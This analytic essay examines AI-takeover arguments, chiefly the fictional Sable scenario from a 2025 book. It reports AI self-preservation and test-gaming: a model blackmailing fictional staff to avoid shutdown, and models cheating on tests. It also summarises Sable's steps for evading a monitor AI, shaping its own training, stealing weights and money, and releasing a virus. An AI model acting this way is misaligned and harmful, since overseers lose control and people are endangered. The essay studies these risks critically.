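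Müller and Cannon also posted their paper to LessWrong for discussion, under the title *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, and some of the replies there were simpler. One commenter, who believes in objective morality, argued that the orthogonality thesis is about combinations of intelligence and goals, not of intelligence and beliefs, so an AI could know that making paperclips is wrong and still make them.

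Another commenter asked readers to imagine that everyone they love is in a secret prison, while they themselves are in a simulation whose characters have no feelings. The prisoners will go free if White wins a certain game of Go in the simulation and will be tortured forever if Black wins. A reader in this position would bribe Black's player, gather as much power as possible and refuse to be turned off. The reader would find it absurd to be told that some things are more important than winning at Go. These thoughts would closely match those Müller and Cannon attribute to AlphaGo+++, and the reader has general intelligence.

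This is a good answer to the claim that the two kinds of intelligence can't go together. A mind can be completely flexible about how it pursues its goals while the goals themselves stay completely fixed. Several people in the discussion doubted that the AIs companies actually build will have such fixed goals. One thought unstable goals were probably the default, because it is hard to keep a goal the same while a system improves itself. But unstable goals are not much comfort either, because, as someone else observed, an AI that rethinks its values might decide that humans are evil beings who have enslaved it.

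In the discussion, a commenter said that few people who worry about AI believe a superintelligence *would* definitely be out of control, and that most believe it *could* be, or that the chance is unacceptably high. The paper's side replied that they had meant "definitely", but conceded that the argument might not require it. The weaker premise still supports the conclusion that there is a risk, though the risk may be smaller.

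### Whether human-level AI avoids the problem

A weak-assumption argument does not entirely avoid the dispute, even though it drops superintelligence, which brought in the first meaning. Karnofsky's AIs rent servers, recruit allies and wait years for the right moment. They have to step back from their tasks, as the general does, so they still need general intelligence, though no more than people have.

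Such an argument doesn't depend on the full orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. It requires only that human-level intelligence be compatible with hostile goals, which history has shown. A commenter on LessWrong listed people with general intelligence and very different aims, including Adolf Hitler, a Buddhist seeking nirvana and Andrew Wiles, who spent years proving Fermat's last theorem. All of them could reflect on their goals and still pursued them. Ricón avoids relying on even this weaker claim by stipulating the AI's goal.

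However, Müller and Cannon's criticism matters when someone uses the human-level case as a lower bound for superintelligence. If they are right that better minds choose better goals, a more capable AI might be less likely to attempt a takeover, even though it would be more likely to succeed if it tried. For example, if human-level AI tries in 20 percent of cases and succeeds in half of them, the risk is 10 percent. If superintelligence tries in only 2 percent of cases, the risk is 2 percent even if it always succeeds. The human-level case would then set a lower bound on superintelligence's ability to take over, but not on the risk that it does. A writer who wants to bound the risk as well has to defend something close to the orthogonality thesis.

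### When the premises change over the years

A historical version of the charge concerns a whole field rather than a single argument. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raised it with audiences who mostly shared his concern about AI. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk to a conference of effective altruists, made a case for "measured skepticism". (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has funded much of the work on AI risk.)

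Garfinkel went through the older arguments in detail in an interview, Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He criticised the "brain in a box" scenario, in which a single system with roughly human abilities appears in a world that AI has otherwise hardly changed. If progress is smoother, people will have lived with many weaker systems first and learned from their failures.

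According to 80,000 Hours, the careers organization that broadcast the interview, Garfinkel wanted the field to keep growing and considered work on AI among the best ways to improve the long-term future. But it bothered him that people had committed millions of dollars and many careers because of arguments that few had examined closely. He also warned that the community had only recently noticed problems in its old arguments, so it should worry about how well it could judge the new ones.

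In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Tom Adamczewski (2019), who worked at the same institute, traces how the arguments changed. He starts from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom identifies misaligned AI as the source of the danger, assumes that AI will probably improve in a sudden jump, and concludes that an existential catastrophe is likely. The jump is important to the argument because it lets one system get far ahead of everyone else and leaves people no chance to learn by trial and error.

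Later writers dropped parts of this argument. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace kept the misaligned AI but not the jump, and argued that human values could gradually lose their influence as AIs spread through the economy. Others worried about people misusing AI, war between great powers, or competition eroding what people value. Adamczewski found that writers had generally made these newer arguments in less detail. He also found that it was often unclear which argument motivated people, and asked them to say which one did.

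The argument's conclusion changed along with its premises, so it is too simple to charge that only the premises changed. Christiano and Grace seemed undecided about whether the harm they described counted as existential, and Adamczewski thought the risks unrelated to misalignment were rarely on that scale. People still gave AI the same priority. The conclusion has since changed further. According to a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, people who care most about the distant future now often focus on dangers they don't expect to cause extinction, such as extreme concentrations of power.

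Some of the apparent shift may also come from who was arguing. In the comments on Adamczewski's summary, one person pointed out that plenty of people in 2010 must have thought misuse was the main danger from AI. The community may have grown to include them, rather than them changing their minds or only recently starting to talk. Another commenter thought that many people who worried about a sudden jump had always given it less than a 50 percent chance, but believed that was enough to justify preparing for it.

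### Several supports for one conclusion

An obvious reply to the historical charge is that several independent supports make a conclusion stronger, because it can still stand if any one of them fails. But as with the dozen technologies in the dispute over nanotechnology, this works only if the supports are in fact independent, and they must also all support the same claim.

Misuse and great-power war are reasons to worry about AI, but they are not reasons to expect an AI takeover, and the remedies are different. The sudden and gradual versions of the takeover argument do support the same conclusion, but they are not independent. Both fail if it turns out to be easy to give AI the goals its developers intend. They also describe alternatives, since progress will be either sudden or gradual. Let d be the chance of a sudden jump, a the chance of takeover if there is one, and b the chance of takeover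 if there isn't. Then

risk = d × a + (1 − d) × b.

Suppose someone puts the chance of a jump (d) at 50 percent, the risk of takeover with a jump (a) at 60 percent, and the risk without one (b) at 10 percent. Their overall risk estimate should be 35 percent. If they later lower d to 10 percent, their overall estimate should fall to 15 percent. To keep it at 35 percent, they would have to raise b to about 32 percent, and they would need a reason other than wanting to preserve their original estimate.

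So the gradual argument can fully replace the sudden one only if a and b are equal, which would mean the jump never mattered. Anyone who thought the jump made takeover much more likely has to become less worried when they stop expecting it. The reply is also stronger coming from someone who held both arguments from the start than from someone who looked for a second after giving up the first. A determined search will usually find a plausible argument for almost anything, so finding one is weak evidence.

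There may be good reasons to raise b. In response to the hope that people would fix misaligned AI while it was still weak, one reader of Adamczewski's summary noted that an early system could be visibly misaligned, hard to fix and still useful enough for people to keep using it. Another reader imagined decades of worsening accidents in which some countries ban AI research and others speed it up because they expect smarter systems to help solve the problem.

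### What evidence could count against the danger

A weak claim can also pass for a strong one if the standard of proof is low. In his 2015 article *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher finds this in Bostrom's book by comparing its argument with a debate about God.

Many philosophers think that pointless suffering is evidence against a good and all-powerful God. A standard example is a deer that dies unseen in a forest fire. They argue that because its suffering seems to serve no purpose, it probably serves none. Skeptical theists reject this step. They argue that God knows far more than we do and may have reasons we could never grasp, so its seeming pointless is no evidence that it is.

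John Danaher, a legal scholar, thinks that Bostrom makes the same move about AI. The natural way to find out whether an AI is safe is to test it many times in a closed environment. Bostrom answers with the treacherous turn, in which a hostile AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending, so good behavior no longer counts as evidence of good intentions. Danaher suggests that if nothing an AI does could reassure us, either the reasoning has gone wrong or we have an additional reason to oppose building such an AI. He is sympathetic to Bostrom and wants to "debug" the argument, but he thinks the debate needs better standards for what people may call possible or probable for a superintelligence.

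The treacherous turn is possible, since people also behave well when someone is watching. How much it weakens the evidence from tests depends on how well the AI can hide its hostility. Suppose a tester thinks there is an even chance that an AI is hostile, and that a friendly AI would pass every test. If a hostile superintelligence would also pass every test, the tester learns nothing from any number of passes. But if a hostile human-level AI would give itself away in 1 percent of tests, the chance that it is hostile falls to about 27 percent after 100 passes and below 1 percent after 500. This calculation assumes that the tests are independent, which would be false if the AI could reliably tell when it was being tested.

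A writer who assumes the AI is no more cunning than a human can't also assume that it never makes mistakes, so the weak-assumption argument is easier to check than Bostrom's. This counts in favor of the weak version as an argument, although an AI that makes mistakes is also less dangerous.

### The accusation by name

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from about 2022, makes the fullest accusation that uses the phrase "motte-and-bailey". It addresses the premise that Müller and Cannon examined, but its complaint is about probability rather than the meaning of "intelligence". The weak claim, or motte, is that almost any goal could in theory go with high intelligence, so AI will not necessarily be kind. The post identifies two stronger claims, or baileys, the first being that there is a substantial chance that AI will be unfriendly. The second, stronger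 still, is that intelligence and goals have almost nothing to do with each other, so AI is almost certain to be unfriendly, because only a tiny fraction of possible goals leave room for humans.

The post accuses Bostrom and another researcher, Stuart Armstrong, of using confusing language, not of dishonesty. "Orthogonal" suggests "uncorrelated" to many readers, which is much stronger than anything the two men argued for. In a small poll the writer ran on what the thesis implies, 14 of 16 people chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship, or only an extremely weak one. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The samples are tiny and the results conflict, so the writer guesses only that 20 to 80 percent of effective altruists familiar with the thesis misread it. Better evidence of the confusion comes from William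 MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, which describes the scenario that people associate with *Superintelligence* and says the AI's aims would "almost certainly" differ from humanity's.

The central point is sound. Most ways of bolting together a pile of steel parts would not produce something that flies, but we can't infer from this that the planes engineers build won't fly, because engineers are trying to make them fly. AI developers likewise want AI that doesn't wipe people out. The post quotes a reply from Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asking why we should expect to hit such a small target without a specific reason to think we will. The developers' intentions are such a reason only if their methods let them choose an AI's goals. The dispute is over whether their methods do, and the orthogonality thesis has no bearing on that.

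Similar complaints appeared in 2025. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* objects that people introduce human-level or superintelligent AI as a speculation with some probability, then treat it as a given that limits every other policy choice. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, accuses them of hiding their conclusion in their definition of intelligence.

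*More Was Possible*, Clara Collier's review of the same book, is more useful because she shares much of Yudkowsky and Soares's worry. She argues that they keep the conclusions of their old argument without defending one of its main premises, a fast takeoff. They are nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone, and they want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier thinks both positions depend on a fast takeoff, which the book discusses in two sentences of its introduction. Yudkowsky replied that his arguments don't depend on one.

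Max Harms, who works at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, defended them in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He agrees that a rapid intelligence explosion is a familiar part of their thinking, but says the core argument doesn't need one, and that catastrophe is the most likely outcome even if progress is fairly slow. Collier had argued that gradual progress gives people more than one try. Harms compares the situation to deflecting an asteroid, where everything we learned from earlier spacecraft would help but we would still have only one chance.

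In her answer, Collier conceded that she had stated the missing premise too strongly. Her main objection remained that without some sharp break between earlier AIs and the dangerous one, the case may be plausible but can't be certain. She said she would have agreed with a book that claimed an unacceptably high chance of everyone dying.

They disagree about b in the formula above. Collier thinks gradual progress leaves a good chance of survival, while Harms thinks catastrophe remains more likely than not. This is an ordinary disagreement about a probability, and it would be unfair to call Harms's side a motte-and-bailey. He says that he is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and that readers may reasonably dispute Yudkowsky's confidence. But "the argument does not need a fast takeoff" can mean either that a catastrophe remains possible without one or that it remains nearly certain, and defending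 the first claim does not establish the second.

### Telling the two patterns apart

Two hypothetical writers, Carla and Dev, both put the chance of an AI takeover at 80 percent, mostly because they expect superintelligence. Both also have an argument that human-level AI could take over, which on its own supports an estimate of about 10 percent.

Carla makes fair use of a lower bound in an essay that assumes AI will never surpass the best humans. She gives the 10 percent figure and asks governments to test new models, investigate accidents and prepare a way to halt development quickly. In one paragraph she says her own estimate is 80 percent, for reasons the reader doesn't have to accept to agree with the rest. When a critic persuades her that a large conspiracy of AIs would probably leak, she lowers the 10 percent to 6.

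Dev claims in an essay that AI will almost certainly destroy us and demands a permanent worldwide ban. A critic attacks his account of recursive self-improvement. Dev replies that the critic has missed the point, because hundreds of millions of human-level AIs would be enough. The critic admits that this is possible. This becomes a motte-and-bailey when Dev publishes another essay a month later with the same certainty and the same demand, and cites the exchange as proof that skeptics have no answer.

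Carla and Dev hold the same beliefs but write about them differently. Carla gives the weak argument a separate number and changes it when someone undermines the argument. Dev uses the weak claim only in replies to critics, and the strong one throughout his titles, summaries and demands. To catch him, a reader would have to compare what he wrote before and after the criticism.

Demanding a ban does not by itself show which claim a writer is relying on, because someone could argue that a 10 percent chance of losing control of the future justifies one. A ban that removed the whole risk would prevent eight times as much risk if the chance were 80 percent, so a writer who starts from 10 percent needs a much stronger case that the ban is worth its downsides. A writer who makes that case is relying on the weak claim, but Dev never makes it.

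Two real papers follow Carla's pattern. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* starts from a chance of at least 1 percent that superintelligence will arrive within five years, and adds that humans could lose power gradually even without sudden jumps in AI ability. It concludes that the risk deserves urgent investigation and investment in precautions. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* tries to assume as little as possible and claims only that the danger is not trivial.

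Karnofsky is a slightly harder case, because someone who read only his essay might think his urgency rested on the claim about human-level AI, when much of it rests on the fast takeoff he expects. But he said so in his interview, whereas Dev would never admit that about his own premise.

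## The slowed-down takeover story in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. But the middle part of the book tells a story in which an AI named Sable defeats humanity before it becomes superintelligent. Harms, replying to Collier in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, explains that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately limited Sable's abilities to show that their core argument doesn't depend on an AI that can improve itself very much.

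### Sable's three stages

The story begins when a company named Galvanic has just trained an AI named Sable and sets it to work overnight on hard mathematics problems. Sable remembers what it learns. It mostly reasons in neuralese, a private code made of long lists of numbers instead of words. It also performs better the more machines it runs on at once, which Galvanic's scientists call a parallel scaling law. AI in Context, a group that later retold the story on video, collected the main technical passages in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

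That night Sable runs on 200,000 chips for 16 hours, or 57,600 seconds, at a rate of 100 lists per chip per second:

200,000 × 57,600 × 100 ≈ 1.15 × 10^12.

If each list is equivalent to one English word, this is about as much thinking as six million people could do in a day, assuming each person thinks 200 words a minute for sixteen waking hours. Ricón's telepathic Google did somewhat more, matching the thinking of ten million people.

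Scott Alexander (2025) summarizes the rest of the plot in *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Galvanic has forbidden Sable to improve itself and has a smaller AI watching for signs that it is trying. Sable gradually starts thinking in concepts that the safeguards don't recognize. It also knows that Galvanic will use the night's work for further training, so it arranges its thoughts to pass its aims on to the version the public will use.

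In the second stage, copies of the public version find each other and start plotting. Some steal Sable's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and others steal cryptocurrency to rent machines that can run them. Sable recruits human helpers, including people who believe it is their boyfriend, and sabotages rival companies. It could try to kill everyone at this point, but then nobody would be left to maintain the data centers. It also puts off making itself much smarter, because a smarter successor might not share its goals.

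Instead it releases a virus that feels like a light cold and, a month later, causes an average of twelve different kinds of cancer in each person. Desperate for cures, humanity gives Sable enormous computing power and puts barely monitored AI to work across the economy. In the third stage, Sable has the resources to build a successor it can trust, and becomes superintelligent. It no longer needs people, and they die because it kills them or because its industry makes the planet too hot to live on.

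To escape Galvanic, Sable has to become far more capable in a single night than its makers expect, and hide it. Afterwards it mostly does what Karnofsky's AIs do when they set up a headquarters: break into computers, find money, recruit people and keep a secret. Designing the virus is much harder, because it is well beyond anything human biologists can design. Only the last stage needs a superintelligence, along with either nanotechnology or many robots to replace human workers.

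So the AI that wins the contest is below superintelligence but clearly above human level. Yudkowsky and Soares assume more about the AI than Karnofsky did, and a skeptic who thinks AI will never surpass the best humans can reject their story from its first night.

### Sounding plausible

In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they wanted "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario" from among the plausible ones. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible. The story could then have jumped from the opening of its first chapter to its last, with Sable easily becoming superintelligent, which they call "entirely plausible". They decided against this because a story that moved too quickly would have felt less plausible to readers.

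They think real events often fail this test. Their example is a headline about xAI, which launched a pornographic anime companion and won a US Defense Department contract while its chatbot was still identifying as Adolf Hitler. Nobody would have believed it in a novel. *Why did you pick this setup?* describes their story as "more plausible, and thus less realistic". They also admit they set it close to the present mainly because that was easier to write.

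The slow version has a weakness that leplen would have recognized. Readers have to believe a long series of small surprises in Sable's middle stage instead of one great leap, and each added step can only make the whole story less probable. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers that Sable has many options at each point and that the story follows one of them arbitrarily.

Suppose Sable faces five obstacles and has one way past each, with a 70 percent chance of working. Its chance of getting past all five is 0.7^5, or about 17 percent. If it has three independent ways past each obstacle, its chance of getting past a given one rises to 1 − 0.3^3, or 97.3 percent, and its chance of getting past all five rises to about 87 percent. Showing that the cryptocurrency theft would fail therefore does little to weaken the argument. But this assumes that Sable can fail at one method and try the next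 without being noticed. An AI caught stealing may not get a second attempt, so having many options helps much less with the steps it has to keep secret.

The authors held back less in the last chapter, which *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* calls their "actual best guess" about technology near the limits of physics. It includes artificial versions of the machinery that builds proteins in cells, tiny drones carrying botulinum toxin, oceans boiled away as coolant, and hydrogen pulled out of stars for fuel. This is the same kind of technology as in Yudkowsky's 2022 lower bound, but here it arrives after the contest is over. The authors add that it doesn't really matter how close to the limits a superintelligence could get. They wanted to convey what was at stake, including for the rest of the universe.

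The slowness is therefore a way of presenting the argument, and the book's conclusion doesn't depend on it. Yudkowsky and Soares say their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book. If someone proved that Sable's plan would fail, they could reply that a real AI would have a better plan, or would become superintelligent sooner and not need one. Even a flawless plan would show only that an AI like Sable could win. The claim in the book's title also requires that developers will build such an AI and that it will almost certainly be hostile.

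This is not a motte-and-bailey in itself, because *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't present Sable as the basis for its certainty, and it warns that the real future will differ from the story. But the explanation of how the story was slowed down is in the supplement, and a reader who misses it could draw the wrong lesson. Sable needs months, stolen money, rented machines and a biology laboratory. Someone who took the story as typical might conclude, like Ricón, that better security in all these areas would be a good defense, and wonder why the book calls for a ban on developing superintelligence instead.

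### The first night

Alexander recommends the book but disliked the story, which he thought sounded like "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi". He objected most to parallel scaling. He thought the authors had invented a technology that exactly justified their disagreement with more moderate people, who expect many competing AIs to improve over several years. If Yudkowsky and Soares think such a technology is likely, he argued, they should have spent more time defending it. If they don't, he saw no reason to include it except to favor their own position unfairly.

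Harms compares parallel scaling to earlier breakthroughs, such as training models to reason step by step before they answer, and says the argument doesn't depend on it. The supplement supports him by sketching other ways the story could have started. In one, AI spreads through the economy over the years without a breakthrough, people patch its faults as they appear, and on an ordinary Tuesday the world passes the point at which coordinated AIs would win if they tried. That opening would have answered much of Alexander's objection, but it is only a paragraph on a website, and the book's story begins with a breakthrough.

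Collier also thought that a fast takeoff played a major role in the story, and she made fun of its "tiny molecular machines with the strength of diamond". Harms replied that the story has no nanotechnology and nothing like an intelligence explosion until Sable has full control of the planet. That is a good answer about nanotechnology because, as titotal said about diamondoid bacteria, a technology that comes after the takeover has no bearing on whether AI could win. But moving the machines to the last chapter gained little, since a critic who shares much of the book's concern picked them out anyway.

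In her answer to Harms, Collier narrowed her objection to the story's first night, when the AI, Sable, gains a new ability and desire to escape. Within months it has taken over. She quoted the book's line, "A new sort of mind begins to think." Another commenter thought she was exaggerating, because Galvanic's engineers had introduced neuralese themselves and real models already cheat on tests they can't solve honestly. In the commenter's view, Sable was doing something familiar with more power.

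Collier makes the best point in the exchange by replying that if Sable is only a stronger version of earlier models, people should be able to learn from those models how to contain it. If Sable is too different for those lessons to help, the story depends on the sudden break that Harms says it can do without. Harms could reply with his actual view, which is that the lessons might be useful and still not be enough. But the outcome would then depend on how good the lessons are, which can't be determined from a story.

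She also doubted the virus. Biologists she had spoken to were extremely skeptical that anyone could do this sort of engineering without many rounds of slow experiments. Fodor made the same objection to Karnofsky, and here it applies to the step of the middle stage that most requires an ability no human has.

The slower pace also created a problem that a faster story would have avoided. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, whose writer has a background in social science and national security, asks why there should be no period in which AI might be able to kill us but might also lose. Very fast self-improvement could mean that this period hardly exists, but the reviewer notes that the story doesn't work this way. The AI could also be smart enough to wait, but the reviewer, like titotal, expects AI near human level to strike too early. According to the reviewer, Yudkowsky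 and Soares avoid this problem by starting the story when Sable is already strong enough to be sure of winning.

The reviewer was also puzzled that copies of Sable work together like a hive mind, since identical twins don't automatically cooperate. Because of the book, the reviewer went from thinking extinction by AI was far-fetched to being unsure about it.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought the authors left out another intermediate stage. Commenting on Raemon's *The title is reasonable* (2025), a defense of the book on LessWrong, he wrote that its thesis felt like a motte-and-bailey. The weak claim is that everyone would die if developers scaled up current methods directly to superintelligence without understanding them any better. The strong claim is that everyone will die on the current course unless there is a miracle or a very long pause. Greenblatt expects AIs below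 superintelligence to do a huge amount of work first, and some of that work could go into making their successors safe. Raemon admitted his own wording had been a little like a motte-and-bailey, but thought the authors' claim clearly covered ordinary progress in understanding AI.

The Sable story includes nothing like Greenblatt's helpful AIs. Galvanic has an AI that watches for forbidden thoughts, but there is no large population of trustworthy AIs nearly as capable as Sable. Many of the authors' more hopeful colleagues are counting on such AIs, although including them would have made the story much longer and more complicated.

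Readers who doubted AI's power may have got more from it. Kelsey Piper, reviewing the book for The Argument in *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, recommended it to anyone whose main doubt was whether a superintelligence could defeat us. She had never doubted this herself, because raising a five-year-old had shown her how badly young children deceive their parents. They don't know which clues will give them away, such as superglue all over their hands, and she expects human plans to trap a superintelligence to fail in much the same way. She thought the weakest part of the argument was the idea that a laboratory might stumble into superintelligence overnight, and she was exasperated at having to search the online notes for missing steps.

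Another safety researcher, Buck Shlegeris, rejected the book's thesis but wrote in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* that the book's first two parts, which include the story, were the best available explanation of the basic risk for a general audience. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* (2025) ran under a summary that called the book a blend of "third-rate sci-fi", low-grade technical analysis and bad geopolitics.

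These few reviews are mostly by people who knew the debate well, so they are weak evidence of how the story affected ordinary readers. They do suggest that the story slows down the wrong part for this audience. Alexander, Collier and Piper all worry about superintelligence already. They doubted that a dangerous AI would appear so suddenly, and Sable's long middle stage comes after it has appeared.

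### AI 2027

Alexander had in mind a rival story, AI 2027, which he published in April 2025 with the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several others. It is a detailed scenario of the next few years. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin summarizes it as predicting superhuman AI by 2027 and either utopia or total annihilation by 2030. Alexander and his co-authors called the scenario their "best guess". Kokotajlo expected AIs to be better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so", according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025).

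AI 2027 assumes more than the middle of the Sable story does. Its AIs become superhuman and improve themselves before they take over, and it is a forecast with dates. Alexander still found it much easier to believe than the Sable story. In it, an AI gradually goes wrong during internal testing, the company releases it for the usual commercial reasons, and people hand it the economy because that makes economic sense. He calls this "a boring story" and means it as praise. Sable, by contrast, has sixteen hours to save itself, then steals cryptocurrency, runs a secret copy in North Korea, collects admirers and releases a plague, and readers could dismiss the story as crazy at any of these twists.

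Alexander suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares made Sable gain power through hacking and biological warfare because they were still answering critics from 2005, who thought people would never be foolish enough to hand control to AI. He thinks people will simply hand over control.

On LessWrong, the book's defenders replied that the two stories address different questions. In AI 2027, people give AI power willingly, partly because they think they are in a race with China. Yudkowsky and Soares asked whether AI could win even if people didn't. The contents page for *Part II* of the supplement explains that Galvanic is fairly careful in order "to provide a challenge to Sable". A careful company puts more obstacles in Sable's way, and Sable needs a clever trick to get past each one, which makes the story more dramatic.

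This is a good defense of the story as a lower bound, since an AI that can beat a careful company can presumably beat a careless one. But the story is a poor forecast, because it gives the AI a harder task than a real AI is likely to face. Many people read stories about the future to find out what will happen, and those who read the Sable story that way will reasonably find it less convincing than AI 2027.

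The two stories also differ in how abruptly AI improves. One participant in the LessWrong discussion guessed that AI 2027 was among the most abrupt 35 percent of possible futures and the Sable story among the most abrupt 15 percent. A company would normally find a poor version of parallel scaling before a good one, and other companies would have AIs nearly as capable as Sable. Sable could take over while far less capable than the final AIs in AI 2027, so readers seem to care at least as much about how AI gets its power as about how powerful it is.

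Critics also attacked the details of AI 2027. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used the example of Linda the bank teller to argue that a vivid scenario makes people overestimate how likely it is. He complained that AI 2027 described no other scenarios with probabilities attached. Harms thinks that the more hopeful of AI 2027's two endings, in which development slows down, is unrealistic. But he wrote in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* that a strong chance of everyone being effectively dead within six years matched his own best guess.

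### The video retelling

AI in Context, the video team at 80,000 Hours, retold the Sable story in a 40-minute video and published a list of eight changes with a reason for each. It made two of them only to keep the video simple, one only to bring Sable closer to current AI, and five for both reasons. The team wanted to show that an AI might become dangerous without any major breakthrough in design, and that more capable versions of existing technology "might be sufficient". It was not criticizing the book's realism. The video is therefore closer to a true weak-assumption argument than the book, which slows the story down mainly to make it easier to believe.

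The most important change is that the video removes parallel scaling. Sable runs as many separate copies instead of one mind spread over 200,000 chips, so the story no longer needs the invention that Alexander objected to. But separate copies have to coordinate with each other. Like Karnofsky's essay, the video therefore assumes less about technology and more about cooperation. The semi-outsider's question about identical twins is harder to answer for this version of Sable.

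The video's Sable also reasons in words, as current models do. This removes another speculative ability from the story, but it makes Sable easier to catch because Galvanic can read its reasoning. The team dropped the passage in which Sable's concepts change until an alarm fails to go off. With these changes, the story depends more on people not checking the reasoning, or on the reasoning not showing what Sable is really doing. Either could happen, but a skeptic can reasonably ask why nobody noticed.

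In the book, Sable influences its own training by repeating useful thoughts while it solves mathematics problems, so that training will strengthen them. In the video, Sable instead fine-tunes itself, directly retraining its own weights. Fine-tuning is a standard technique and requires much less ingenuity, but Sable must be able to change its weights and have machines to do it on. A company could refuse to give an AI that access, but it can hardly avoid training an AI on the AI's own answers if that is how its training works.

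Sable also has no long-term memory in the video. The only reason the team gives is simplicity, but the change means the story assumes one fewer advance in AI. It also makes a long conspiracy harder, because an AI that can't remember its plan has to write it down somewhere.

In the book, Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, but it hides this to avoid attention. The video's team left this out, partly to make Sable more like current systems. The video's story therefore doesn't require an AI that can find such a proof and has the foresight and self-control to hide it.

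The team also removed Sable's specialized versions for simplicity, including one it builds for biomedical work. This shortens the story, but its assumptions are just as strong. If Sable still has to design a virus that nobody else could, it needs the same knowledge of biology whether or not viewers see the tool it uses.

The page that accompanies the video, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, links to the list of changes and to several critiques of the book. Under the heading "How Realistic Is the Sable Story?" it also gives sources for individual parts of the plot, including research on models that resist being shut down, a report of a model that seemed to realize it was being tested, and a single model run that produced unusually large progress. These are good evidence that some of the story's elements exist separately, but Sable needs all of them at once. For the biology,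 the page cites Anthropic's explanation of why it takes the risk from language models seriously. The explanation gives a reason to be careful but doesn't address the objection from the biologists who told Collier that the virus would take a great many experiments.

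## Amodei and Soares on whether to argue the milder claim

The Sable video makes weaker assumptions about technology than the book does, but keeps its AI hostile. By contrast, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) assumes extremely capable AIs but claims only that they might turn against people. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Nate Soares thinks that anyone who privately expects something worse should say so.

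### A country of geniuses

Amodei asks readers to imagine that they are national security advisers assessing the threat from a new country that appears in about 2027. It has 50 million inhabitants, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. The inhabitants represent copies of an AI running in a data center. Each copy can do whatever a person can do through a computer, including directing laboratory experiments and giving instructions to humans, and can work for weeks without help.

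Amodei's numbers vary a little. In the formal definition, which he repeats from an earlier essay, the computers that trained the AI can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In the thought experiment, AIs can work hundreds of times faster than humans, yet the country takes only ten mental steps for each of ours. At ten times human speed, 50 million copies would do as much thinking as 500 million at human speed. That is about one and a half times as much as the 317 million AIs in Karnofsky's essay, which were no cleverer than skilled people.

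Amodei writes that this country of geniuses would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world if it chose to. Although the geniuses have no bodies, he argues that they could take control of self-driving cars and other existing robots, design new ones, and pay or manipulate people to do the rest. Like Karnofsky, he discusses whether the AIs could take over before he discusses why they might try.

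### The milder case for misalignment

Amodei rejects two extreme answers to the question of motive. One is that AI can't go rogue, any more than a robot vacuum cleaner can, because developers train it to follow instructions. He thinks experience has already shown this to be wrong. For example, when Anthropic told Claude in a laboratory test that it was about to be shut down, Claude sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown, and other companies' models often did the same.

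Amodei rejects the other extreme, the view that training will inevitably make powerful AI seek power. The reasoning behind it is that power helps with almost any task, so an AI that has learned to do many different tasks will have learned to want power. Amodei thinks this mistakes a vague argument about incentives for a proof. It also assumes that an AI single-mindedly pursues one goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found that models absorb a range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from.

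Amodei prefers a "more moderate and more robust" version of the pessimists' position. He argues that AIs behave strangely for many reasons, and that some of this behavior will be focused and persistent, and some will be destructive. An AI might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that humans deserve to die for eating animals, or conclude that it is in a video game and has to eliminate the other players. His argument does not depend on any one of these stories, so refuting one weakens it only slightly.

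Amodei's claim is milder than a quick reading suggests. He denies that misalignment is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles". He calls it a real risk with "a measurable probability", but doesn't say what that probability is.

Amodei also makes his opponents sound more absolute than some of them are. He presumably has in mind, among others, Soares and Yudkowsky's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *The Problem* (2025), an introduction for the public, MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond soon and aggressively. That estimate is extremely high, but it depends on what governments do.

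Amodei therefore weakens a different premise than Karnofsky and Ricón do. They stipulate that the AI tries to take over, and argue that a fairly modest AI could succeed. Amodei thinks the very strong AI he describes could probably succeed, and argues that the chance of it trying is too high to ignore. A reader who gives that AI a 5 percent chance of trying, and a 60 percent chance of succeeding if it tries, should put the risk at 3 percent.

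Amodei's argument does not help with a skeptic who thinks superintelligence is impossible. An AI that far surpasses every living expert and thinks many times faster is a superintelligence by most definitions, and at one point Amodei writes of everyone having a "superintelligent genius" in their pocket. He also assumes recursive self-improvement. AI already writes much of Anthropic's code, and he thinks one generation of AI may be able to build the next by itself within a year or two. His argument does not rely on nanotechnology or on the claim that AI is hostile by default, but his other assumptions are close to those of the people he criticizes.

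### What Amodei would do about it

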